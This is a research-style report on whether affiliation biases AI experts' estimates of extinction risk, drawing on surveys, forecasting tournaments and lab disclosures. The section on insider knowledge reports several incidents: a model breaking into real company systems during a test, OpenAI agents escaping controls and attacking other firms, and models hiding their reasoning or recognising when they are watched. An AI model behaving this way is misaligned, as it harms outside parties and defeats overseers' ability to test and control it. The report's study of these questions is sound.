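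Even if chief executives exaggerate the risk for profit, that is little evidence that ordinary researchers do. A researcher at Anthropic would profit from exaggerating only if the statement influenced lawmakers, the resulting law hurt rivals more than Anthropic, and the share price rose. A reprimand from the communications department is a much more immediate prospect. Some of what researchers say is also poor advertising for a company that sells itself as the responsible lab. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that when Coxon resigned, Hubinger replied that Coxon was right and that Anthropic had no plan yet.

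### Safety and advocacy groups

Self-selection pushes estimates from safety and advocacy groups upward, and its direction is clearer than that of any other pressure on the groups discussed here. Someone who puts the risk at one in a million will rarely spend a career on it, so safety and advocacy groups recruit mostly from people who were already worried. Their average estimate will be high even if every member reasons carefully and answers honestly.

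Money and status probably push the same way, since groups like MIRI depend on alarmed donors. Defenders reply that people who understand AI well enough to work on its safety could usually earn far more by building it, so greed is a bad explanation for their choice.

The reply works against the accusation that people feign worry for money, but less well against the concern that people who were sincere when they joined become biased over time. Someone who turned down a high salary to work on AI risk has a strong motive to keep believing the sacrifice was worthwhile. Colleagues who made the same choice will tend to agree and will rarely question it closely.

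Some groups also have reasons to give lower estimates. A group that asks donors to pay for a solution needs the problem to look solvable, and a 99% chance of extinction suggests that it isn't. Groups that want meetings with ministers may prefer a figure like 5% because it sounds sober. High estimates therefore help with fundraising only up to a point, and they help groups that lobby governments less than groups that rally people who are already convinced.

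Some of the money for AI safety work comes from the labs. In 2026 Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards. Charities of many kinds are now seeking donations from the company's newly rich employees, and any safety group that gets them will depend partly on Anthropic's share price. Someone who sorts experts into "industry" and "safety" would miss that connection.

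### Academics

A professor who predicts human extinction risks looking foolish to colleagues, especially in departments where few people take the idea seriously. This pressure should be strongest on junior academics, who need those colleagues' approval for jobs and grants, and weakest on someone as established as Hinton. A few academics gain attention from a dramatic warning or dismissal, but most never give an interview. Researchers who study present harms, such as discrimination by algorithms, have another reason to dismiss extinction risk, since they compete with extinction researchers for funding and public attention.

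Universities also depend on the industry. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe several ways technology companies can shape academic research without fraud. In one, called industrial selection, a company funds scientists whose methods or opinions already suit it and leaves them free to work as they like. The funded scientists publish more, win promotion and later decide as editors and reviewers what others can publish. In heart medicine, drug companies funded researchers whose methods tended to make certain drugs for irregular heartbeats look safe and effective, and many of them rose to the top of the field. Money caused this distortion without anyone having to change their mind, so in this report's terms it is a selection effect, and questioning each scientist's honesty would not uncover it.

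Companies can also influence the results by choosing how strict a statistical test to use. Meta, which owns Facebook, accepted a lenient threshold when its researchers looked for benefits to users' well-being. Its collaboration with academics on possible harms to the 2020 US election used a much stricter one. People who stayed off Facebook cast 2.6% fewer votes for Trump, a difference that chance alone would produce about 1.5% of the time. After correcting for the number of things it had tested, the team treated the result as not significant. Both standards are defensible, but applying the lenient one to benefits and the strict one to harms makes a product look better than it is.

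Companies can also influence academics by controlling access. Academics who want to study the most capable AI models need the labs' permission and often their computers, just as social media researchers need the platforms' data. Bak-Coleman and colleagues report that X told some researchers to delete their data or pay $42,000 a month. Many ties to companies also go undisclosed. Meta's research blog names more than a thousand people the company has funded, but Bak-Coleman and colleagues found only 472 publications in which independent academics acknowledged its money. Because one figure counts people and the other counts papers, they don't give a rate of concealment. The team attributes the gaps to lax habits in the field rather than deceit.

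Most of this evidence concerns social media, and its implications for extinction estimates are unclear. Bak-Coleman and colleagues expect companies to favour research that makes their products look harmless, which would push academics' estimates down. But they also describe companies funding research on real problems that draw attention away from their own products, as Coca-Cola did with research on exercise and obesity. If AI companies find it more convenient to discuss extinction than today's harms, as Mulgan suspects, industry money could raise academics' estimates of extinction risk while lowering their estimates of other AI risks.

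Many academics have never worked through the arguments. Extinction from AI sounds like science fiction on first hearing, so unfamiliarity probably lowers estimates more often than it raises them. It can still raise them, because someone who has to produce a number on the spot may write 5% when an hour's thought would have led to 0.1%.

### Forecasters are selected too

If some superforecasters study AI, conclude that it may well kill everyone, and leave forecasting to work on the problem, those who remain will be less worried on average than the original group. Critics of safety researchers often treat superforecasters as a neutral comparison, since nobody becomes one by worrying about AI. But anyone who objects that worried people select themselves into safety research must accept that the same process removes worried people from forecasting, and from academic departments when researchers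 leave for safety groups.

This symmetry argument shows that the two averages are skewed in opposite directions, but not that they are equally skewed. If five worried people leave a pool of several hundred forecasters, the pool's average barely moves, but the small organisation they join may consist entirely of worried people. The selection effect is therefore probably much larger among safety researchers than among forecasters, though a user would need to know how many people have moved to be sure.

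The reason experts moved also matters. If temperament decided who left, the best guess is the average estimate of the whole group before anyone left. If people left because they had studied the question longer, their estimates contain knowledge that the remaining forecasters lack, so the best guess is closer to theirs.

### Statements that cost the speaker something

A statement against interest is useful evidence because people who don't believe it have little reason to make it. Suppose a warning costs nothing to issue, and one in ten researchers who privately think the risk is serious will issue one, while one in twenty of the others will do so for the attention. Believers are then twice as likely as the others to warn. If a warning instead costs $2 million, and only one in fifty believers and one in a thousand of the others issue one, believers are 20 times as likely to warn, so a warning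 is stronger evidence of sincerity. But 98% of believers stay silent in the second case, so the rarity of such warnings doesn't show that few insiders are worried.

Kokotajlo comes close to the second case. He quit OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to disparage the company, even though refusing could have cost him $2 million in equity. Alexander reports that Kokotajlo puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80%. The strength of the signal depends on what he expected to lose when he refused, whatever happened to the shares later. His refusal was also tied to speech, since he could have left quietly and kept the money. Coxon's loss of equity, which Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, is a slightly weaker signal, because people forfeit unvested shares when they leave for any reason, including exhaustion or a better job.

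Hinton probably gave up less relative to his means when he left Google in 2023, because he was in his mid-seventies and already famous. But he was warning against a technology he had helped invent. Few scientists want to say that their life's work may turn out to be a disaster, so Hinton had more reason than most to conclude that it wouldn't. Bengio turned to campaigning the same year, with much the same reputation at stake.

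The same test applies to people who play down the risk. A campaigner who told donors that the danger was smaller than they feared would be speaking against self-interest, and so would a safety researcher who cut an estimate from 50% to 2%. Such reversals would get far less press coverage than a resignation in protest, so anyone who relies on the news will hear more warnings than reassurances from people speaking against their own interests, even if the two are equally common.

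A statement against the speaker's own interest shows that the speaker is sincere, but not that the speaker is right. Kokotajlo's willingness to lose $2 million is good evidence that he believes his 80% estimate, but only weak evidence that the estimate is correct. Amodei's warnings can't settle the argument about fear-mongering, because they count as statements against interest only if they hurt Anthropic, and Sacks disputes that they do.

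Former employees know the labs from the inside and no longer draw a salary from them, but the ones who speak publicly are not a representative sample. Most people who leave a lab for ordinary reasons never announce what they think about extinction, so the public hears mostly from those who left because they were worried. Many also take on a new affiliation. Kokotajlo's nonprofit exists to warn about AI, and his sacrifice gives him a reason to keep thinking that the warning was justified. The average estimate from former employees is therefore probably too high as a guide to what lab staff believe, and the average from those who stayed is probably too low.

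### Direction and confidence by group

The ratings below concern only the direction of each pressure. A pressure whose direction is certain may still be too weak to matter.

| Group | Mechanism | Effect on stated risk | Confidence in the direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab employees | Worried people decline to join, or leave | Lower | Moderate; low at Anthropic, which also attracts worried people |
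| Lab employees | Confidentiality and communications rules | Lower in public | High |
| Lab employees | Wish to agree with managers | Towards the managers' view | Moderate |
| Lab employees | Wish to see their own work as good | Lower for their own lab, unclear for the total | Moderate |
| Lab employees and leaders | Shares, including pledged shares | Lower when addressing investors, otherwise unclear | Low to moderate |
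| Lab leaders | Advertising AI's power or shaping regulation | Higher in public | Low |
| Safety and advocacy groups | Recruitment of people already worried | Higher | High |
| Safety and advocacy groups | Donations, status and past sacrifices | Higher, up to a point | Moderate |
| Safety and advocacy groups | Wish to seem credible to governments | Lower | Low |
| Academics | Fear of looking foolish to colleagues | Lower | Moderate |
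| Academics | Industry grants, data and computing access | Lower for present harms, unclear for extinction | Moderate for present harms |
| Academics | Little exposure to the arguments | Probably lower | Low |
| Forecasters | Worried members leave for safety work | Lower, probably by little | Moderate |
| Former lab employees | Worried people leave and speak out | Higher | High |

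## Checking whether estimates differ by affiliation

People who work on AI safety are more worried about catastrophe than other AI experts. That is the only clear difference by affiliation in recent surveys, where industry staff and academics give similar answers. The surveys provide little information about frontier labs, because few lab employees took part and researchers usually grouped them with other company employees.

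### Safety researchers are more worried

Field asked AI experts whether catastrophic risks from AI are overstated, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and industry staff 3.57. Safety researchers also firmly rejected the claim that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, averaging 1.29 against 2.93 for academics and 2.71 for industry staff.

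Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly people who had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. About 10% replied, and he ended up with 111 respondents. The averages for the smaller groups are based on far fewer people, probably seven safety researchers and fourteen industry staff, because every average for safety researchers is a multiple of 1/7 and every industry average is a multiple of 1/14 (1.57 is 11/7 and 3.57 is 50/14, rounded).

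Seven people are enough to show a difference as large as the one between safety researchers and academics. Given how widely answers varied across the sample, that gap is about 3.6 times what chance would typically produce between groups of these sizes. The gap between industry staff and academics is smaller than chance would typically produce. If one industry respondent had strongly disagreed instead of strongly agreeing, the industry average would have dropped to 3.29 and the gap would have nearly disappeared.

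More importantly, most of the seven safety researchers came through the Cambridge ERA:AI Fellowship, which also paid for the survey. Like colleagues at one lab, the seven should count as fewer than seven independent opinions.

Someone like Hubinger would also have had to choose between Field's categories of "industry" and "safety researcher". That choice can create a gap between the two groups. Suppose a lab employs two safety researchers who answer 1 and eight engineers who answer 3.5. The lab's average is 3.0, but if the two safety researchers choose "safety researcher", the industry average becomes 3.5.

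The groups disagreed less about what to do. Industry staff leaned towards agreeing that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, with an average score of 3.71. They also rejected the claim that safety work often slows progress and wastes time more strongly than any other group did, though with fourteen people that could easily be chance.

### Does knowing the arguments make people worry?

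Safety groups recruit people who are already worried, and that alone could produce the gap. Field favors a different explanation, that many skeptics don't know the safety literature. Of his respondents, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. The term means that advanced AI systems tend to pursue certain subgoals, such as self-preservation, whatever their main goal is. People who knew the idea better were less likely to call the risks overstated. Among those familiar with "scalable oversight", methods for supervising AI systems more capable than humans, 15% thought people could always turn an AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

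The link is weak, however. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with calling the risks overstated, so it accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers. Causation could also run the other way, since people who worry about AI have more reason to read about it. One of the terms on Field's list, "coherent extrapolated volition", is Yudkowsky's name for what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed. Anyone who knows the term has probably spent time among people who take extinction seriously. Safety researchers knew less than the others about some standard machine learning methods, so each group had gaps.

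In a small experiment within his survey, Field randomly gave each participant one of four short texts and asked for their views before and after reading it. Three texts warned about advanced technology, and the fourth was a magazine article about AI that mentioned neither human-level AI nor extinction. Concern rose slightly, but too little to rule out chance. The result gives little support to the idea that skeptics would change their minds if they heard the arguments, though five minutes of reading is a weak test and months of study might have a larger effect.

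### Industry staff and academics give similar answers

Larger surveys also find little difference between industry and academia. In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues. Respondents had to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than people. Their median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad long-run result, such as human extinction, was 5%, and the mean was 9%.

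Grace and colleagues looked up the gender, region, citations, PhD start year and sector (industry or academia) of 369 randomly chosen respondents. Most of these had no statistically significant connection with views on when such machines would arrive or how well things would turn out. The exceptions they describe concern gender and region, so working in industry presumably made no significant difference. A modest gap could go undetected in a sample of that size, but one as large as the gap between Field's safety researchers and everyone else would probably have shown up.

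Seniority also had little effect on estimates of extremely bad outcomes. Marks's observation that senior employees at AI developers tend to be more worried may still be right, since Grace and colleagues studied published authors in general. But the pattern doesn't seem to hold for AI researchers as a whole.

A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 researchers in over 90 countries an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that only about 3% named existential risk, and that the share was similar in academia and industry. Malicious use, other misuse, misinformation and job losses came up more often. Karanam did most of the sorting by hand and separately counted another 4% who named the problem of aligning or controlling AI.

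The Forecasting Research Institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel in June 2025 and asks the same people new questions every month. At launch, the panel had 76 computer scientists, 76 industry staff, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists, plus 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. The institute compared every pair of expert groups on each question about the pace of AI progress. Of the 408 comparisons, 32 showed a statistically significant difference.

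The institute calls this similar to what chance would produce. At the threshold it used, chance would produce about 20 on average, so 32 is somewhat high. But people who expect fast progress in one area tend to expect it in others, so a single chance difference between two groups can show up on many questions. If real differences exist, they are small or confined to a few topics.

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) compared forecasts from academic economists, AI company employees, AI policy researchers, superforecasters and the public. It found that the groups differed little compared with the disagreement within each group. For example, economists on average gave a 39% chance that AI progress would be slow up to 2030, the public 41% and superforecasters 45%. Among those from AI companies and policy organisations, a quarter put the chance at 16.5%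 or lower and another quarter at 60% or higher.

If that pattern also holds for extinction, an aggregator can infer little about someone's views from their workplace alone. Based on Field's figures, and assuming each group's answers vary about as much as those of the whole sample, a randomly chosen industry respondent would be more skeptical than a randomly chosen academic roughly 57% of the time, only slightly above the 50% expected by chance. An academic would be more skeptical than a safety researcher roughly 84% of the time.

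### Agreement about progress is not agreement about danger

Most of the evidence from the panel and from Karger and colleagues is about how fast AI will advance and how it will affect the economy, and people who agree on both can still disagree about whether AI will kill them.

The panel turned to catastrophe in May and June 2026. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the question was how likely AI is to cause the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population within a five-year period. The median expert gave these answers:

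| If AI progress up to 2030 is | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These medians cover all the experts together, so they don't show whether industry staff were more or less worried than academics. But the two groups could give different overall estimates even if they agreed on how dangerous AI would be at any given pace of progress. If everyone accepted the 2% and 10% figures for 2100 and we ignore moderate progress, someone who thinks rapid progress has a 20% chance should put the overall risk at 3.6%, and someone who thinks it has an 80% chance should put it at 8.4%. If lab employees gave higher estimates because seeing new models first led them to expect faster progress, others could check that expectation within a few years.

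Superforecasters were not consistently calmer than experts here, though people often cite them as the calmer group. They gave a 70% chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in a single event by 2050, while the median expert gave 62%. But where the two groups disagreed about AI progress in the panel's first three rounds, superforecasters usually expected less of it. Which group looks more worried therefore depends on the question. Superforecasters were much less worried than experts about extinction in the 2022 tournament, but we can't infer from that how they see smaller disasters.

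### Few respondents work at frontier labs

Estimates from an "industry" category are weak evidence of what frontier lab staff think, because the category can include engineers at banks, startups and chipmakers whose employers neither gain nor lose when the public worries about extinction. When the panel launched, only 20 of its 76 industry members worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, and Nvidia mainly sells chips.

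With so few, lab employees could hold very different views without affecting the published result. Suppose the 20 lab employees all put the risk at 20% and the other 56 industry members all put it at 5%. The industry median would be 5%, the same as if everyone had said 5%. The mean would be about 9%, which would suggest that some people gave higher estimates but not show that they worked at labs.

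Karger and colleagues recruited more precisely, seeking research and engineering staff at organisations behind frontier models, organisations with top-scoring models and highly funded AI startups. They ended up with 27 industry staff and 25 policy researchers, whom they combined as "AI experts" in most of their analyses. This makes sense for a study of economists, but it hides the comparison that matters here, because the policy researchers work at think tanks and research institutes, which have quite different reasons to lean one way or the other. If company staff had leaned towards lower estimates and policy researchers towards higher ones, the differences could have cancelled out in the combined figure.

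The panel's category of policy specialists is just as mixed. It includes people from the AI Now Institute, GovAI, RAND and the Foundation for American Innovation, which have different funders and views on how to govern AI. Differences among their estimates could cancel out in the group's median.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* and recorded frontier AI companies as a separate category of employer. Nine experts chose that category, compared with 102 at universities. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, so fewer than nine people from frontier companies may have rated any particular risk.

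| Survey | Experts | Frontier lab staff | Result by employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field | 111 | Counted with industry staff or safety researchers | Safety researchers far more worried, industry and academia similar |
| Grace and colleagues | 2,778 | Counted with other industry staff | Apparently no significant link with working in industry |
| Karanam | Over 4,000 | Counted with other industry staff | About 3% most worried about existential risk in both industry and academia |
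| Forecasting Research Institute | 339 at launch | 20, including Meta and Nvidia | Few differences, on questions about AI progress |
| Karger and colleagues | 121 | At most 27 | Small differences, on questions about AI and the economy |
| Saeri and colleagues | 272 | 9 | Too few lab staff for a useful comparison |

### The people who don't reply

Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts, and 147 (3%) completed the survey. Such a low response rate could cause non-response bias, the error that arises when people who ignore a survey would have answered differently from those who reply. The survey took eight hours on average and paid $100 an hour, which is probably less tempting to a lab engineer than to a junior academic. The economists who took part were younger and less experienced than those invited.

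Grace and colleagues did better, with a response rate of 15%. They offered $50 for a survey that took about 16 minutes, and described the topic only as the future of AI progress so that people with strong views on extinction would not be especially likely to take part. They then compared random samples of respondents and non-respondents. Industry staff were only 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, so if 30% of non-respondents worked in industry, about 18% of respondents did.

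An imbalance of that size does little harm by itself. Suppose industry staff put the risk at 4% on average and academics at 10%. With those proportions, the survey average would be 8.9%, while the true average among everyone invited would be 8.3%. Analysts can also correct for the imbalance by giving each industry answer more weight. Karger and colleagues reweighted their economists' answers by experience and region, and the main results barely changed.

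Analysts can't correct so easily for a difference within each group between people who replied and people who didn't. If the 15% who replied gave an average estimate of 9% and the 85% who didn't would have averaged 3%, the true average would be 3.9%, even if the two sets of people matched exactly in employer, age, gender and citations.

Field warns that people who care about AI risk may be keener to answer surveys about it, as do Saeri and colleagues. This is a particular concern for Saeri and colleagues' survey because they let experts nominate themselves as well as inviting them. Of 826 people whose invitations they could track, 20% completed the survey. Grace and colleagues defend their survey by noting that only about 10% of their respondents had thought a great deal about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. That makes it unlikely that committed campaigners dominated the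 sample. But respondents who had thought more about the risks also gave higher estimates, so the average would still be too high if such people were even moderately more likely to reply.

Non-response could distort a comparison between employers more than it distorts an overall average. A worried lab employee may ignore a survey because of the company's communications rules, while a worried campaigner is glad to answer. The two groups' estimates would then appear further apart than they are. Anonymity should help, but only if employees trust it, and one of nine respondents from frontier labs may reasonably wonder how anonymous the answers will be.

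### Wording can matter more than the employer

On average, Saeri and colleagues' experts gave a 21.5% chance that dangerous AI capabilities would cause a catastrophe by 2030 if nobody took extra precautions. By contrast, the panel's median expert gave a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe by then, even if progress was rapid. A reader might conclude from this difference that Saeri and colleagues had recruited experts who overstate the risk.

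Most of the gap probably comes from the definitions. Saeri and colleagues counted an outcome as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion or did comparable damage to something like democracy or privacy. The panel's definition required the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity, or over 800 million people. Saeri and colleagues also reported means, while the panel reported medians, and a few very high answers can raise a mean considerably. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, the mean for extremely bad outcomes was nearly twice the median of the same answers.

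Even small changes in wording can affect estimates. Grace and colleagues asked half their respondents in how many years machines would have a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task. They asked the other half how likely this was within certain numbers of years. Respondents asked the first way put the 50% point 17 years away, while those asked the second way put it 34 years away. Grace and colleagues also cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the researchers asked. The estimates were much lower when people first saw the odds of other unlikely events. AI experts are probably harder to sway, but even a small fraction of that effect would outweigh any difference between industry and academia.

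The same problem explains why the London survey and the survey by Grace and colleagues seem to contradict each other. Only 3% of researchers in the first named existential risk as their greatest worry, while 38% in the second gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome. The same person could be counted in both figures. A researcher who thinks extinction has a 10% chance, and that AI-assisted fraud is already happening, may well write "fraud" when asked what worries them most. Karanam presents the London result as a corrective to headlines about extinction. The result shows that most researchers have other priorities, but not that they think the probability of extinction is low.

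The statement in Field's survey that catastrophic risks are "overstated" has a similar weakness, because people judge it against whatever they have been hearing. An academic who puts the risk at 5% and has just read Yudkowsky would agree, while a safety researcher who gives the same estimate but whose relatives think the whole idea is absurd might disagree. Some of the gap in Field's survey could therefore come from differences in what people read and hear.

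A fair comparison between employers uses answers to the same question from the same survey. If a lab employee's p(doom) from a podcast differs from an academic median from a questionnaire, the difference may come from the definition, date or wording as well as the employer. The date can matter even when the question stays the same. Between 2022 and 2023, the mean estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome in the surveys by Grace and colleagues fell from 14% to 9%, while the median stayed at 5%.

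### What a survey can't show about the cause

Even a perfect survey at a single moment could not explain why safety researchers are more worried, because selection, incentives and better information would all produce the same averages. Employers could also still be influencing estimates despite the lack of a gap between industry and academia. If lab employees knew of dangers that would justify an estimate of 15%, but their incentives led them to say 5%, they would appear to agree with academics who said 5% without having either the knowledge or the incentive.

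Researchers could learn more by following people who change jobs. Suppose academics' risk estimates average 5% and lab staff's average 10%. If those who moved from universities to labs already averaged 10% before they left, the gap is a selection effect. If they averaged 5% before the move and 10% a year later, the new job changed their views, through either incentives or information.

The panel could support a study of this kind because it questions the same people repeatedly over three years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports how members' answers to a question about AI's impact on society by 2040 changed over nine months. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 on a ten-point scale, and about a quarter of participants moved by more than a point in either direction. People change their minds that much without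 changing employers, so a handful of job moves would prove little. Researchers would need dozens of moves and a comparison group of similar people who did not change employers.

An experiment could test more directly whether incentives change what employees say in public. Researchers could randomly ask half of a lab's staff for estimates that would appear under their names, and the other half for anonymous ones. Random assignment would make the two halves alike in knowledge and prior beliefs, so a clear gap between their answers would show the size of that change. The experiment would not detect employees who had sincerely come to believe what suited their employer, because they would give the same answer either way.

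## Checking what insiders know and how accurate they have been

The best reason not to discount lab employees' estimates is that they know things outsiders don't. They use new models before release, hear first when a safeguard fails, and can search internal records. This knowledge is most useful for judging what AI can do now and how well its makers control it, and much less useful for judging whether AI will kill everyone. The main forecasting record on AI risk groups lab staff with other experts, so we can't tell from it whether inside knowledge has made lab staff more accurate.

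### What lab staff learn before everyone else

In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into a real company's systems during a cybersecurity test. The test instructions described the environment as a simulation with no internet connection, but a setup error had connected the model to the internet. Anthropic made the incident public in September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), which also described three similar incidents that the company had disclosed in July. An outsider estimating in the spring how often models attack real systems during tests would not have known about any of the four.

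Most Anthropic employees would have missed the January incident too. The company first searched about 141,000 transcripts and didn't find it. Staff found it in August while collecting transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. They then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious. Nobody outside Anthropic could have run that search, but working there gave employees no advantage until someone ran it.

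OpenAI's staff had a similar head start. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026) says that AI agents began escaping OpenAI's controls in May 2026 and were attacking other companies by July. OpenAI disclosed this at the end of July, and METR showed in August that it was much worse than the first announcement implied. Yudkowsky and his co-authors campaign against building such systems, but their argument here rests on dates that anyone can check.

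Labs also know about their own mistakes. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers models the company had not released. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* highlights several lapses that the company's report revealed. Anthropic had let its grading process see models' written reasoning, which can teach a model to hide its reasoning. It had also trained a model directly on misaligned behavior during a production run, and had let unrestricted, unmonitored agents work with sensitive resources.

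Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, calls the gap between labs and outside scientists a "massive information asymmetry". In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she says it keeps those scientists from contributing much to discussions of safety standards. An aggregator who gave every lab employee half weight in June 2026 would have halved the influence of the only people who could have known about these failures.

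### Which parts of an estimate this knowledge improves

Private evidence from a lab can show how fast AI is improving and whether current controls work, but not how governments would react to a dangerous AI, whether rival companies would stop in time, or how hard it would be for an AI to kill every human. On the last three questions, a lab engineer has much the same evidence as a historian or a biologist, and often less training in using it.

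A rough calculation shows how much the private evidence could matter. Suppose an outsider reaches a 2% risk of extinction by multiplying four probabilities:

- 40% that AI far more capable than people arrives by a given date
- 50% that its developers then fail to control it
- 50% that the rest of society fails to contain it
- 20% that it goes on to kill everyone

If a lab's results made it certain that such AI would arrive, the estimate would rise to 5%. If they also made it certain that control would fail, it would rise to 10%. An insider who agrees with the outsider about society and about how hard it would be to kill everyone therefore can't justify a figure above 10% by citing secret evidence about capabilities and controls. Such evidence could, however, lower the estimate to zero if it proved that the controls will always work.

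Hubinger's views show the difference between what insiders observe and what they infer. Writing as evhub (2025) in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, he said that most current models seemed to him "pretty well aligned", but that he was very worried about future ones. His opinion of current models draws on his work at Anthropic, so it deserves extra weight. His worry about future models depends on his published argument about how alignment will get harder, which outsiders can assess.

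Insiders may also be losing some of their advantage in judging how well controls work. In *Personal Statement on AI Risk*, a researcher who has spent almost five years at OpenAI argues that models increasingly recognize when people are watching them. If so, good behavior in a test is weak evidence of how a model would act when it believed no one was watching. Anthropic's risk report lists as a limitation that models may notice tests more often than the company believes. Lab staff would still have far more test results than anyone else, but those results would be less informative.

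### The 2022 tournament

*Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which compared subject experts with superforecasters, people with a record of good forecasting. Between June and October 2022, 89 experts and 80 superforecasters answered questions about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. They went through four stages of forecasting and discussion, and the institute rewarded them for accuracy and for written reasons that improved other people's forecasts.

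The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median superforecaster gave 0.38%, about an eighth as much. Both figures date from 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, so they are a poor guide to what either group thinks now.

People have suggested that the gap arose because the experts understood AI better, or because the superforecasters better understood how rarely dramatic predictions come true. The tournament also included short-range questions, partly so that the institute could compare the two groups' accuracy without waiting for the extinction questions to be settled.

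### How accurate the two groups were

By September 2025 the institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Its main finding on AI, summarised in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, is that both groups underestimated progress, the superforecasters by more. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened.

| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
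| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts gave each result between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the four results were independent, someone who had trusted the groups equally should now favor the experts' view of AI progress by about 65 to 1. But language models improved at all four tasks for much the same reasons. If the four results should count as only one, the odds drop to between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1.

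Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that chance could easily produce. Both did far better than a sample of the educated public.

The experts lost their lead on subjects such as climate technology, where they and the superforecasters both expected too much progress and the experts expected more. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines captured about 10,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, against median forecasts of 320,000 from superforecasters and 600,000 from experts.

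The AI and climate experts therefore both expected faster technological progress than the superforecasters did, but only the AI experts were more accurate. They may have known more about their field, or they may have been as enthusiastic about new technology as the climate experts and happened to work in a field where that made their forecasts more accurate. Four related benchmarks aren't enough evidence to tell which explanation is right.

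Individual forecasters from both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, more than five times the largest gap between groups. On questions like these, combining forecasts would have improved accuracy much more than working out which group to believe.

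The institute had also hoped that short-range accuracy would show whose long-range views to trust. It found almost no correlation between how well participants did on the 38 questions and how worried they were about extinction. This weakens the case for weighting risk estimates by past accuracy, though it doesn't prove that skill is irrelevant. With so few questions, many of them about slow-moving trends, luck could hide a modest connection.

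More questions will resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. These questions will show how accurate lab staff were only if someone scores them separately, because the published results compare superforecasters with domain experts, a category that doesn't distinguish an OpenAI engineer from a professor.

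### Predictions by lab leaders

Lab leaders have made public predictions with dates, but these are often hard to score. In March 2025 Amodei said AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Six months later this was false if he meant the software industry as a whole, though he said it had come true for many teams at Anthropic.

Hinton made a clearer mistake while he worked at Google. In 2016 he said people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Hospitals still needed radiologists in 2021 and kept training them.

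Both men expected change too soon, whereas the tournament's participants underestimated how fast AI would progress. But two well-known predictions are too few to establish a track record, and people tend to remember the ones that failed. A fair test would collect all the dated predictions that lab leaders made over some period, including the dull ones, and compare them with outsiders' answers to the same questions at the same time. It would also need probabilities, because someone who says a thing "will" happen may mean 60% or 99%, and a single miss counts much more against a forecast of 99%.

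Even a good record of this kind would mostly concern the speed of AI progress. It would help a user judge the first of the four probabilities in the calculation above, but would help little with the last two.

### Why eight weeks of discussion changed so little

If inside knowledge explained most of the disagreement about extinction, people's views should move closer together once they had shared what they knew. The Forecasting Research Institute tried something like this in April and May 2023 for its study *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. It recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who weren't, and asked them to find out why they disagreed, a method known as adversarial collaboration.

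The skeptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The worried participants were all domain experts, and the institute found them through the effective altruism community and staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project. The institute chose both groups because they disagreed, so their estimates don't represent experts or superforecasters in general.

The participants read background material, wrote forecasts and talked online and by video for eight weeks. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31. The worried group's median estimate of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the skeptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The worried group's final estimate was still more than 160 times the skeptics'. Many of those who changed their estimates didn't attribute the change to the arguments they had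 heard.

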